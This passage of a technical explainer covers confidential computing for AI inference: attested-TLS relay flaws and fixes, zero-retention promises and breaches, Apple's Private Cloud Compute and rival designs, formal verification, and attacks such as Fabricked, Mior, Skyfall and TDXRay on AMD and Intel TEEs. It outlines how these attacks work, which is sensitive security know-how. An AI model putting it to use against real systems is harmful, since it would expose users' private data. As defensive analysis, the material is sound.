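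Other vendors say the flaw doesn't affect them. Van Lare (2026), writing for the confidential-computing software vendor Anjuna, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke a protocol construction but not the hardware or remote attestation. He recommends attesting each TEE first, giving a shared secret only to those that pass, and building the connection from that secret.

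Van Lare is right about where the flaw lies, and the fixes below need no new chips. But he overstates the security of his alternative. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could forge a report and receive the secret, and if the secret leaks from any TEE, whoever obtains it can pose as an attested machine. His account also omits the leaked key that the 7.5 rating depends on.

### Tying the report to the session

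A report tied to a secret of the current session defeats the relay even if the certificate key leaks. TLS has a function for this, the *exporter*, which lets both ends calculate the same value from the session's secrets without revealing them. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, describe how Cocos AI 0.9.0 uses it. After the handshake, the client sends a nonce, and the VM requests a report containing

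hash(public key ‖ exporter(label, nonce))

The client calculates its own hash in the same way, from its side of the connection. In the example with small numbers, the client's exporter value would come from 14 and the TEE's from 20, so the hashes wouldn't match.

Oina and Miladinovic say this reaches level 2 and call it the practical state of the art for intra-handshake attestation. But their diagram places the exchange after the handshake, and the exchange follows the IETF's main post-handshake proposal. That proposal uses *exported authenticators*, an existing method for presenting additional certificates over an open TLS connection, so TLS doesn't have to change.

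Post-handshake attestation runs after the connection opens, so an application could send records before the check finishes. Long connections also need repeated checks, because the machine's state may change. Jonathan Hoyland told the March meeting that, according to his formal analysis, two exported authenticators on the same connection aren't tied to each other. A second report could therefore come from a different device. Sardar expects runtime measurements to prevent this, but his model so far treats those measurements as constants.

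### The dispute at the IETF

The working group, SEAT, has to choose between these approaches. Its charter forbids changes to TLS's existing messages or to the way TLS derives keys. Eric Rescorla, who edited the TLS 1.3 standard, objected in *draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation and the charter* that the main intra-handshake draft "plainly violates" this rule by adding a message and extending the key derivation. He gave no opinion on its security. In March, the draft's presenter, Yaron Sheffer, said it now fitted the charter and asked the group to adopt it. Sardar, a co-author of the rival post-handshake draft, disagreed.

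An intra-handshake check can stop a bad connection before it opens. Its supporters have since added a post-handshake stage for repeated checks. Sardar and colleagues reply that a service that needs post-handshake checks anyway could run one at the start and drop the intra-handshake check. Their argument seems stronger, provided the client software reliably holds back its data until the check is complete.

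IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* shows that by September 20 the group had adopted only the document on use cases. The chairs want the group to agree on these before it compares solutions. An older intra-handshake draft was withdrawn in July, and its successor and the post-handshake draft were both still individual proposals. Companies therefore have no agreed standard to follow.

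### TLSLatch

TLSLatch (Gu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) leaves the application, the TLS library and the certificates unchanged. An *observer* program inside the confidential VM watches for the server's Diffie–Hellman value, gʸ, and confirms that it belongs to an active connection on that VM. The observer then requests an attestation report containing a hash of this value.

On the client's side, a *gate* lets the first message out and holds back the rest. The gate opens only if the hash in the report matches the gʸ the client received. Traffic then flows normally, with no second layer of encryption.

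gʸ is public, but copying it doesn't help an attacker. With the small numbers from before, the TEE sends 11 and the attacker would send 10. If the hospital receives 10, the report for 11 doesn't match. If the attacker forwards 11, the report matches, but the attacker doesn't know the exponent 9 and can't calculate the keys. TLSLatch thus stops the relay without putting a shared secret in the report, although Sardar and colleagues consider one necessary. Its written proof depends on the observer, the VM's operating system and its TLS library all working correctly.

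A small request took 6.1 milliseconds on Linux, 10.5 on macOS and 13.0 on Windows, which was 2.9 to 5.8 milliseconds more than ordinary TLS. A 64-megabyte transfer took less than 5% longer. The slowdown is greater on busy servers, because each new connection needs its own report and the chip takes about 3.4 milliseconds to produce one. With 64 requests in progress, the server completed 271 per second, compared with roughly 3,075 for ordinary TLS.

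A batch mode recovers most of that speed by checking many connections with one report. But the confirmation arrives more than four seconds after the oldest connection in the batch, and by then the hospital may already have sent a record to the wrong machine.

Gu, Chen and colleagues ran their tests on server chips from the Chinese company Hygon, so the timings may differ on Intel and AMD machines. Their proof excludes resumed connections, which reuse secrets from an earlier session to save time. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't control another TEE that the client would accept, so an attacker with a stolen certificate key and a compromised TEE could still divert the hospital's connection.

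TLSLatch also requires the TLS connection to end inside the confidential VM. In many cloud services, the connection ends at a gateway, which decrypts the traffic and distributes it among servers. Alibaba's confidential AI service therefore encrypts each request a second time, with keys established through an attested key on the server that runs the model. This prevents the gateway from reading the request, but the attested key is used for many sessions, so anyone who steals it can impersonate that server until Alibaba replaces the key.

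## What does a matching measurement say about what the service does with the data?

Even if every earlier check has passed and the measurement matches the developer's published value, the developer's program could still copy every record to a file outside the VM. The measurement is only a hash of that program, so the attestation report would still be valid.

The checks can also be too narrow. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes an audit of six TEE-based AI systems that found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases, verification could pass even though the service ran a different model from the one the user had approved.

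The hospital therefore needs someone to read the program, and a way to confirm that the measurement matches the program they read. It also needs to know that it is getting the same program as everyone else.

### Promises of zero retention

Most AI services promise zero data retention (ZDR) instead of offering evidence. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to *inference providers*, the companies that run the models. Its *Zero Data Retention* defines ZDR as not storing a customer's data for any period of time. The promise can have exceptions. For example, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, even for ZDR customers, so that people can review and report them.

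*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published in November, describes how the security company Dragos tested such promises. Over several months, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a fake Amazon cloud key tied to an empty account. If anyone tried the key, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from.

At least three providers showed signs of a breach, and none of them knew until the researchers told them. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language digest on anoni.net, reports that thieves took every request Dragos sent to one provider during several short periods, and that somebody tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen requests included some marked zero data retention (ZDR). Dragos also found resale marketplaces where each request goes to the cheapest seller,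 who can read and keep the prompts by turning on a log.

Some of the problems did not involve theft. The Chinese AI company MiniMax acknowledged that its security monitoring had saved web addresses from some forwarded requests, including zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests, and had automatically opened some of them. It said it had since turned this off for the affected routes and had found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to outsiders. Kang adds that the software company Notion disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a ZDR contract.

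OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its zero data retention (ZDR) list. An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model. OpenRouter removed some of the endpoints only as a precaution, so not all 125 necessarily involved a broken promise. This kind of test catches a leak only when somebody uses the bait, so a provider that stored every prompt would still pass if nobody used it.

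### From source code to measurement

With a TEE, an outsider can in principle check a promise like this by reading the source code. But the measurement covers the binary, the machine code that a compiler produces from the source. If the service has a *reproducible build*, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets the same binary, bit for bit. The hospital's auditor can then read the source, compile it, calculate the measurement and compare it with the one in the attestation report.

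Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons. The compiler may insert the time of day, or the build may download a library that has changed since last week. The auditor then gets a completely different hash and can't tell whether the cause is a timestamp or a hidden logging function. Researchers can still study the binary if the developer publishes it, but machine code takes much longer to understand than source code.

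The measurement also has to cover everything that affects the data. Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* reports an audit of Venice, an AI service whose encrypted requests went to an enclave run by another company, Phala. Bednar found several gaps:

- The enclave built its code at start-up from a stored cache instead of running a fixed binary, so the measurement didn't identify the exact program.
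- Somebody could have given the enclave a key for remote administrator access, and the attestation report would not have revealed it.
- The measured settings allowed public logs, and error messages that could contain fragments of failed requests.
- The model's weights and the software serving them were outside the measured part.

Bednar still considers this much better evidence than a promise not to log. He could find the gaps because much of the system was open to inspection.

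### Transparency logs

A developer could publish a clean release for auditors and run an altered one for the hospital. If the developer also chooses which measurements the hospital's software accepts, the altered release passes the check. A *transparency log*, a public list of approved measurements that nobody can edit unnoticed, makes the substitution visible. The hospital's software accepts only measurements on the list, so the developer has to publish the altered release's measurement before running that release for the hospital.

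Such logs usually arrange their entries in a hash tree. The log hashes each entry, then hashes neighbouring results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the *root*, remains. Any change to an old entry changes the root. The service can show that a release is in a log of a million entries by supplying about 20 hashes, which the hospital's software can use to recalculate the root.

The developer could still keep two logs and show one to the hospital and the other to researchers. The logs would have different roots, so the hospital and researchers could detect this by comparing the roots they receive.

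A log doesn't prevent a developer from approving harmful software. It creates lasting evidence, which helps only if somebody examines the releases.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple launched the best-known system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), in 2024. It handles requests from Apple's AI features that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements:

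1. **Stateless computation.** The service uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards, including in logs.
2. **Enforceable guarantees.** Technical mechanisms enforce the privacy rules, and those rules don't depend on outside equipment such as a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers.
3. **No privileged runtime access.** Apple's staff have no special way in, even during an outage, and can't load extra software to create one.
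4. **Non-targetability.** An attacker can't go after one chosen user without attacking the system broadly, which Apple is more likely to notice.
5. **Verifiable transparency.** Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the live service runs the same software.

Apple originally met these requirements with servers built on its own chips. Their operating system has no remote shell, which administrators normally use to run commands on a distant machine, and no general logging system. Only a fixed set of audited messages and statistics can leave the server, so a researcher can concentrate on a short list of permitted outputs instead of looking for every place where a large program might write a log.

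The server runs only code that Apple has signed and that a security processor, the Secure Enclave, has loaded. Nobody can add code while the server is running. The Secure Enclave generates a new random key for the server's data storage at every restart and never saves the old one, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

### The route of one request

When a user's phone needs help from PCC, the request takes this route:

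1. The phone assembles the prompt, the choice of model and its settings. It attaches a little routing information and a single-use credential, neither of which identifies the user.
2. Traffic to Apple passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address.
3. Apple's load balancer picks a group of servers that are likely to be free. It doesn't know who is asking, so it can't send a chosen person's request to a compromised server.
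4. The phone checks each server's certificate and measurements. It rejects any server whose software is missing from the public log.
5. The phone encrypts the request and wraps the key so that only the accepted servers can recover it.
6. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The credential uses a *blind signature*, which lets Apple sign a number without seeing it. In a toy version with arithmetic modulo 33, Apple's public exponent is 3 and its private exponent is 7. The phone picks 9 as its credential and 2 as a secret blinding factor. It computes 9 × 2³ = 72 and sends Apple the remainder, 6. Apple raises 6 to the seventh power and returns the remainder, 30. The phone divides by 2 and gets 15, which is Apple's signature on 9. Anyone can check the signature with the public exponent, because 15³ = 3,375 leaves a remainder of 9.

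When the phone later presents 9 and 15, Apple can tell that the signature is genuine, but it saw only 6 and 30 when signing. The real system uses enormous numbers, and for each of Apple's past signatures, some blinding factor could link that signature to the credential, so Apple can't tell which phone received the credential. This hides who sent a request, but a prompt that contains a patient's name still reveals the name to the server.

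Apple assumes a skilled attacker might get hold of a server. It photographs the components at high resolution during manufacture and seals each machine with a tamper switch. It checks the machine again at the data centre, where an outside observer monitors the process. The phone encrypts each request for only some of the servers, so one compromised server could read only a small share of the traffic.

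Outsiders can inspect much of PCC, but Apple publishes only part of the source code. Apple logs the measurement of every production release and publishes the binary within 90 days, or sooner if an update replaces it, so a harmful release could run for weeks before researchers could examine it. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open research system modelled partly on PCC, points out that outsiders can confirm what PCC runs but can't rebuild it. Its larger objection is that Apple both runs the service and vouches for the hardware, so users have no independent party to rely on if Apple's keys or staff are the problem.

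### The move to Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres for its most demanding features, such as AI agents that use other software. The new servers use Intel TDX processors, NVIDIA GPUs (Blackwell models, according to Google Cloud) and Google's Titan security chip. Google owns the machines, but Apple controls the PCC software, and Apple devices accept only releases that Apple has approved.

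The design goes further than an ordinary confidential VM. Apple doesn't rely on the chip alone to keep out the host's software, partly because a privileged attacker on the host could use side channels. It also counts the firmware and the host's operating system as part of the trusted computing base and applies its rules on transparency and staff access to them too.

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in PCC. A verifier that checks the ledger can reject a genuine chip that isn't listed, which it couldn't do with an attestation report alone. Apple's announcement doesn't specify whether the user's phone or Apple makes this check.

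For any component that an attacker could use to steal user data, Apple requires the software attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An attacker who stole one vendor's attestation key would still have to defeat the other vendor's check. How much protection this adds depends on how independent the vendors are.

Inside the VM, a separate process handles the first data to arrive from the network for each request, and the shared model software restarts often. An intruder who gets in through a malformed request is therefore confined at first and has limited time to collect other people's data.

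Apple promised to publish all binaries for the Google servers and give researchers access to live machines in a research mode. But in June it was still adding protections and expected to continue throughout the summer preview, so early users didn't have all of them.

### Other designs

Google's Private AI Compute runs its models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. According to InfoQ (2025), it also uses a TEE based on AMD's technology. The user's device connects to a front-end server in a TEE, and Google describes the rest as a chain in which each server relies on the next. The other servers join only after passing attestation. Because the device connects directly only to the first server, the user relies on Google's software to check the rest.

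The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google routes requests through outside relays, uses anonymous tokens and removes shell access from its TPU servers. The security firm NCC Group audited the system and found a side channel. *OpenPcc* criticises Google for publishing neither source code nor binaries. *OpenPcc* is inconsistent about who vouches for the hardware. Its text says that Google vouches for its own, as Apple does for PCC, but its comparison table gives Google full marks for separating the service operator from the party that vouches for the hardware.

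Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the firm's pre-launch audit of Meta's Private Processing. The audit missed the relay attack but found several other flaws that undermined the system's privacy, all of which Meta fixed. Trail of Bits concluded that any unmeasured input or missing check can become a vulnerability.

Smaller companies such as Tinfoil, Phala and NEAR AI sell TEE-based services built on standard hardware. NEAR AI publishes its code, dependencies and configuration files. *OpenPcc* (June 2026) aims to let any company with Intel and NVIDIA hardware build its own version, with every measurement reproducible from public source code.

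| System | Who can inspect the code | Who checks the evidence | How requests are unlinked from users | What is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's PCC | Anyone can inspect the binaries and some source code | The user's device, using a public log | Outside relay and blind-signed credentials | Nothing after the response |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Auditors admitted by Google | The device checks the first server, and Google's servers check the others | Outside relays and anonymous tokens | Nothing at first; a planned memory is encrypted with keys on users' devices |
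| Meta's Private Processing | Auditors such as Trail of Bits | The user's app | Outside relay and anonymous credentials | Nothing after the session |
| NEAR AI | Anyone, including source code | The customer's software, with volunteers checking separately | Customers use API keys, which belong to an account | No private data in the model service |
| OpenPcc | Anyone, who can also rebuild it | The client, using a result signed by Intel's service | Outside relay | Nothing after the response |

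The entries describe what each system is designed to do. Only the code and the evidence can show whether it does so.

The OpenPcc tests used an eight-billion-parameter model on one H100 with Intel TDX. The baseline was the same serving system with the hardware protection off. Over 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size, the wait for the first token rose by a median of 6.73%, and generation speed fell by a median of 3.78%. The wait grew most, by 28.9%, for a single very short prompt. The client, gateway and model all ran on one physical machine, so these figures exclude delays from the internet and the relay.

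Full attestation took about two seconds, because it involves Intel's and NVIDIA's online services, but one result can serve many requests. If N requests share a result, the cost per request is about

2,032 ÷ N + 1.5 milliseconds

which comes to 22 milliseconds for 100 requests and under 4 for 1,000.

The prototype's checks are looser than the design suggests. Its client accepts processors that Intel labels "OutOfDate", which means they lack current security fixes. The paper's security argument assumes that the client also verifies the kernel and application, but the only processor-side software measurement the paper lists for the prototype is the firmware's. If the prototype checks nothing more, an operator could replace the model server with one that logs prompts. This is fixable, but Kang's audit found the same kind of gap in other systems.

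### What auditors caught and missed

Two incidents in November 2026 bear on whether openness is enough. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that the three providers OpenRouter dropped apparently included Phala, which runs only TEE-based services. Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attacker also had to break into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller argues that the TEE would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

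Another developer had already publicly reported production traffic passing through Phala software in a bypass mode. *Is private inference real yet?*, Miller's public dashboard, re-checks the attestation evidence of about twenty providers every day, and Phala's service fails its test for backdoors and debugging routes. An automatic check that only compares the measurement with Phala's own reference value wouldn't catch this problem, because the two values also match when the reference value comes from the same insecure setup.

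NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack on one server that was running the published software inside a working TEE. The attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and could run code on the server. On November 8, the attacker could have watched requests there, including confidential ones. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents that weren't running in a TEE.

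Miller traces the attack to two weaknesses. SGLang's function for updating a model's weights can run code contained in the data it receives, and NEAR AI had never set the administrator password that should protect it. A bug in NEAR AI's own proxy let an outside request reach the function. The attacker changed nothing that the launch measurement covers, so a customer who checked it would have seen nothing wrong.

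The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July. In August it noted the missing password, and in September it noted that only the proxy protected those functions from outsiders. It missed the bug in the proxy and did not notice that one of the functions could run code.

Volunteers also missed a flaw in Venice's encryption. A user's software encrypts the prompt but sends the key for the reply separately and unencrypted, and Venice's server rewrites that part of every request. Anyone who controls the server could insert their own key and read the replies. The flaw went unnoticed in four reviews of the relevant code since March, including one by Miller and two by Bednar, until a researcher known as KTibow reported it in November.

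Miller knows of only one professional audit of this shared software, a 2025 review of the framework behind NEAR AI's and Phala's services, and of no bug bounty that covers these services. Published code therefore gives the hospital less assurance than it might expect, since a few unpaid reviewers can't examine every release of a large, fast-changing system. The hospital could reasonably ask who last audited the exact release it is about to trust.

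### Proving that a program keeps nothing

An auditor reads code and tries examples, so they can miss a rare path through the program. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that a property holds on every path the proof covers. In December 2026, Kang presented Confine, a project that applies this method to data retention through two designs.

The first, Verity, is a service built to be verified that runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its central property is that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns through the requesting client's encrypted channel. Verity's proofs also cover how the service creates workers and reuses private memory.

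This is a stronger property than ordinary memory safety, which only prevents a program from reading outside its permitted memory. A language model stores intermediate values from earlier tokens in a *key-value cache* to avoid recalculating them. In Kang's example, the service handles Alice's medical record and then a request from Bob. If it reuses the cache without clearing it properly, Alice's data could influence Bob's answer even though every memory access was valid.

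The second design, Bastion, starts with llama2.c, a small existing program that runs Llama models. Kang's group and the company Intrinsic Technologies left it unmodified and proved that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files, and that it can write output only to one private pipe, a channel to another program. The result holds for any weights in the layout of Llama-2-7B, so the developer can retrain that model without a new proof. The proof is about the compiled binary, so it doesn't depend on the compiler having translated the source correctly.

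The client still needs the TEE with either proof. The proof describes what the approved software can do, and attestation shows that this software is running and holds the key the client is using. The client has to check both before sending any data. The guarantee assumes that the chip keeps intruders out, nobody has stolen its attestation key, and the mathematical model of the program and the machine matches the real ones.

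The guarantee also covers only the property that was proved. Bastion's proof shows that the model program can send output only to the pipe, but whatever reads from the pipe could still save the text. For the hospital, a complete proof would have to cover every program the data passes through, from when the VM decrypts the record until the encrypted summary leaves.

The verified programs are also much smaller than commercial ones. A service like NEAR AI's relies on SGLang, GPU drivers and a proxy, and neither Verity nor Bastion covers any of them. An equivalent proof for NEAR AI would have had to cover both SGLang and the proxy, because the attacker needed a flaw in each.

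## Can a hostile operator break in with software alone?

Every check described so far, including Kang's proofs, depends on the processor keeping the operator out of the confidential VM. The operator's administrator can replace the hypervisor, install altered start-up firmware and restart the machine, all without opening the case. Confidential VMs are designed to keep this administrator out, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers repeatedly broke in in the laboratory, on both AMD's and Intel's chips.

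### The table that records who owns each page

Encryption stops the hypervisor from reading a VM's memory but not from tampering with it. On AMD's chips, the same data at the same address in one VM always gives the same ciphertext. A hypervisor could save a page's ciphertext and write it back later, and the VM would keep running with the old data.

*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) explains how SEV-SNP prevents this with a *reverse map table*. For each page of physical memory, the table records who owns the page and the address the owner uses for it. The processor checks this entry on each access and blocks the access if either doesn't match. A similar check stops devices such as network cards from accessing a VM's pages.

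The table is in ordinary main memory, so its entries must also protect the table itself. AMD's security processor, the small core that measures VMs and signs their reports, fills in the table when SEV-SNP starts.

The security processor also keeps a protected page for each VM that records the VM's launch measurement and debugging policy. If the policy allows debugging, the hypervisor can have the security processor decrypt the VM's memory. Without breaking any encryption, an attacker who can alter this page can turn on debug mode after the hospital has checked the report, or swap the measurement so that the security processor signs a false report.

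Start-up is a weak point because the table can't protect itself until it is complete. *RMPocalypse* (2025) exploited this on all three generations of AMD chips that support SEV-SNP.

### Attacks on the chip's internal network

A modern server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network, which AMD calls Infinity Fabric. The security processor's reads and writes cross this network to reach main memory. The start-up firmware (UEFI, often still called the BIOS) sets some of the routing rules, because the motherboard's maker knows which devices are attached. AMD doesn't trust this firmware and relies on the security processor to check and lock the rules.

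In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) replaced part of the firmware on their own server, and SEV-SNP still started as usual. They couldn't change the network's routing rules for main memory, but they could change its rules for devices, which took priority. When the security processor tried to fill in the ownership table, its writes went to the wrong place. The table stayed blank, so the hypervisor could read and change a VM's memory and forge its attestation reports.

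Giersfeld and colleagues needed to control only the hypervisor. It isn't allowed to change the chip's most sensitive settings, so they used the security processor, which is. They made the address range of an internal component overlap with a page of memory, then asked the security processor for a routine operation that wrote to that page. The chip's internal network sent the write to the component instead. They used the component to switch off the check on devices, forge reports and enable debugging. The attack took between 1 and 25 milliseconds and always worked.

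*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that relies on outdated data rather than redirection. Processor cores hold recent data in caches, and the security processor normally checks them for a newer copy before using main memory. A hostile hypervisor could turn that check off. The security processor then read outdated values, and a core emptying its cache could overwrite what the security processor had just written. The attack used this to forge the records kept about a VM and put the VM in debug mode.

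AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes this last attack as dependent on precise timing and rates it 4.0 out of 10. Schlüter and Shinde report that the attack succeeded every time on two generations of chips, which is hard to reconcile with AMD's description.

AMD's severity scores are generally a poor guide for the hospital. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives Fabricked a score of 5.9 and lists no loss of confidentiality, although the attack lets the hypervisor read the VM's memory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives 4.6 to StackWarp, in which the hypervisor corrupts the stack pointer, a value that a program in the VM uses to track its place in memory. According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker can use StackWarp to recover a private key from one faulty signature and run code in the VM's kernel. The standard scoring system gives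 a flaw a lower score if the attacker needs administrator privileges, which makes sense for an ordinary server but not here, where the attacker is the administrator.

### Mior

Mior became public in November 2026. Like Fabricked, it leaves the ownership table unfinished, but it exploits a separate flaw that the Fabricked fix doesn't correct.

According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team at ETH Zurich altered the BIOS to leave the chip's memory-routing settings unlocked. During start-up, they diverted the security processor's writes into the memory of a graphics card they controlled. They chose a card because it can return the values it receives, and they believe the security processor reads those values back to check them. *Mior* (2026) calls this "device-as-memory".

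Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table in main memory was still uninitialised, including the entry that should have protected the table itself. The hypervisor could then rewrite the protections on any page.

In one test, the team enabled debugging on a confidential VM that had it disabled, then used the security processor's debug commands to read and change the VM's memory. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. In a second test, they copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, whose attestation reports then described the harmless software.

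The second result would defeat the hospital's main check. The hospital would send a new nonce, and a genuine security processor would use a genuine key to sign a report containing it. The measurement would match the developer's reference value, leaving the firmware version as the only possible reason for the hospital to refuse.

To use Mior, an attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS, and the machine must contain a device such as a graphics card. The operator of an AI server already meets these conditions. An intruder with a stolen administrator password would find Mior harder than BreakFAST because they would also have to install altered firmware and restart the server.

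The team ran Mior on a single Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135. They think the two previous generations may also be affected, but they had no machines from those generations whose BIOS they could change. Both tests worked even with *ciphertext hiding* turned on. This optional feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a VM's memory, but it doesn't help when the security processor does the decrypting.

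AMD's new firmware for the security processor is dated August 12, three months before the attack became public. AMD planned to send server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December.

### Skyfall

Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week, reads data that the processor leaves in a cache. It does not tamper with the ownership table.

The L1 cache, the smallest and fastest, can hold a piece of data in one of several slots. To save time, an AMD processor predicts the slot from a short hash of the address before it finishes checking the full address. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the prediction is sometimes wrong. The processor then discards the result, but it may already have begun work on the wrong data, and an attacker can detect this by timing instructions. AMD disclosed the first attacks of this type, *transient scheduler attacks*,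 in July 2025.

*SKYFALL* shows that the processor also calculates these hashes for physical addresses, including ones that ordinary software can't use. A hypervisor can exploit this by deliberately making a VM fail to start. When the start fails, the processor has already cached part of the VM's saved state, and it skips the usual cleanup. The hypervisor can then pick an address of its own with the same hash and recover the leftover values.

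The team recovered a VM's register values and a disk-encryption key. To make the key easier to get, they changed the test VM's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. A real attacker would have to stop the VM at the right moment, which the team says is possible with an existing technique for running a VM step by step. Even a small leak of this kind can do damage. For example, an operator who stole a weight key could decrypt the weights already on its disk.

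AMD assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-40671. Its microcode fix is also dated August 12, with platform firmware due in November.

AMD earlier said its Zen 5 chips were not vulnerable to two of the 2025 flaws. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that AMD now says the chips are vulnerable to both, and to a third flaw. Owners of Zen 5 servers may therefore have had no reason to act for up to 16 months. Inside a VM, these three flaws can let one program spy on another, so the developer has to update the VM's own operating system as well. As of November 12, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had fixed the newest flaw only in its unstable branch. Neither AMD nor Google reported that anyone had exploited the three flaws.

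### Intel TDX

AMD's chips have suffered more of these attacks partly because they are easier to study. AMD has published source code for some of its firmware. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine how Intel checks its internal network, but gave up because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. The lack of an Intel version of Fabricked is therefore weak evidence that Intel's design is safer.

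The strongest recent software result against TDX came from a review Google did with Intel in mid-2025. Operators sometimes move a running VM to another machine, for example before maintenance. The TDX module on the new machine imports the VM's settings, including the one for debug mode. Google found that a hostile host could change these settings after the module checked them but before it used them.

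According to Google's researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, the host could turn a VM that allows migration into one that allows debugging, and then read its entire decrypted state. It could also build another VM from that state. Because migration can happen at any time, the hospital could have checked an accurate report in the morning and still had its records exposed that afternoon. Intel (2026) rated the set of flaws that included this one, CVE-2025-30513, as high severity and released the repaired module on February 10, 2026. The hospital could also have protected itself by refusing VMs that allow migration, since the attack worked on those.

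Reviewers had found serious flaws in the module before. Intel's account of a joint review with Microsoft lists three that let an attacker forge attestation data or take over the module completely. Intel helped look for flaws in these reviews, and an independent researcher without access to its engineers would have had a harder job.

TDX also leaks through caches. Intel built in a defence against single-stepping, in which the hypervisor interrupts a VM after every instruction to watch its progress. *TDXploit* bypassed that defence and could take one step every 3.7 milliseconds. It also recovered an encryption key by observing 8,986 encryptions in a program that looked up table values at memory positions that depended on the key.

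### Prompts that leak through the tokeniser

Language models have the same weakness where text enters the system. The *tokeniser* converts a prompt into tokens, the numbered pieces that the model works with. It normally runs on the CPU and uses lookup tables.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OTRO*, explain how this reveals the text. Suppose the prompt contains the word "flu". The tokeniser looks up the letters f, l and u, then checks whether it can join f with l or l with u. If it next looks up the pair "fl" and u, it must have joined the first two letters. The tables stay at the same addresses until the program restarts, so an operator who knows which address holds which entry can follow every step without decrypting anything.

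Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, did this to an unmodified VM on Intel TDX. They sent their own prompts to locate the entries, then used Intel's page-management functions and cache timing to see which 64-byte blocks the VM touched. The prompts they reconstructed were more than 90% similar to the originals across several model families. For the hospital, this is as bad as the operator reading memory directly, because each prompt is a patient's record.

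Earlier cache attacks also targeted language models. In *I Know What You Said* (2025), Gao, Hu and colleagues recovered input and output text from models running on a local machine. *Spill The Beans* (2025) recovered 80% to 90% of a secret access key in a single observation, but only about 40% of ordinary English. Hornetz and colleagues showed that a TEE doesn't prevent this kind of leak.

Neither vendor treats the result as a flaw in its chips. Hornetz and colleagues report in *TDXRay* (2026) that Intel advises developers to follow its guidelines for preventing such leaks in their own software, while AMD places the techniques outside the SEV-SNP threat model. They object that developers lack practical tools even to measure the leakage. On the project's website, they also suggest changing the hardware to label each cache entry with the identity of the VM's encryption key, which would remove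 one of the timing signals.

A program can hide its lookups with *oblivious RAM*, which makes any two equally long sequences of lookups look alike from outside, but this slows the program considerably. Hornetz and colleagues measured slowdowns of 53 to 369 times for a simple version. Lee and colleagues tuned a similar method, but it still slowed the tokeniser by a factor of 19.3, which made users wait about three times as long for the first token. Moving the tokeniser to the GPU, where the operator can't see the lookups, slowed it by a factor of more than 600.

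OTRO, which Lee and colleagues proposed in June 2026, starts from an older scheme called square-root oblivious RAM. The program stores the table in random order with some dummy entries mixed in, and keeps entries it has already fetched in a small private list. For each lookup, it scans the whole list. If the entry is there, it fetches a dummy from the table; otherwise it fetches the real entry. The operator sees one new random position each time and can't tell whether it held a real entry or a dummy. But the standard scheme has to reshuffle a table of N entries after √N lookups, so a table of 10,000 entries must be reshuffled every 100 lookups.

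Lee and colleagues noticed that a tokeniser only reads its tables. OTRO can therefore keep several copies, each in a different order, and reshuffle one while others are in use. It also enlarges the private list and splits long prompts into chunks, so that the GPU processes one chunk while the CPU prepares the next. On a TDX machine with an H100, three of the four models produced their first token as quickly as they did without protection, at prompt lengths typical of real services.

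The operator can still see how long a prompt is, though padding prompts to a few standard lengths makes this less informative. OTRO covers only the conversion of text to tokens and back. A program that the developer adds to look up patients' names or filter certain words could leak in the same way. The hospital can check whether a release includes the defence, because the measurement identifies the software.

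### How long the flaws stayed open

AMD released fixes for Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus in the same period:

| Attack | Reported to AMD | Fixes sent to makers of standard servers | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | August 2025 | November 26 to December 15, 2025 | April 14, 2026 |
| BreakFAST | September 26, 2025 | November 26 to December 15, 2025 | May 12, 2026 |
| Staleus | September 2025 | November 26 to December 15, 2025 | June 9, 2026 |

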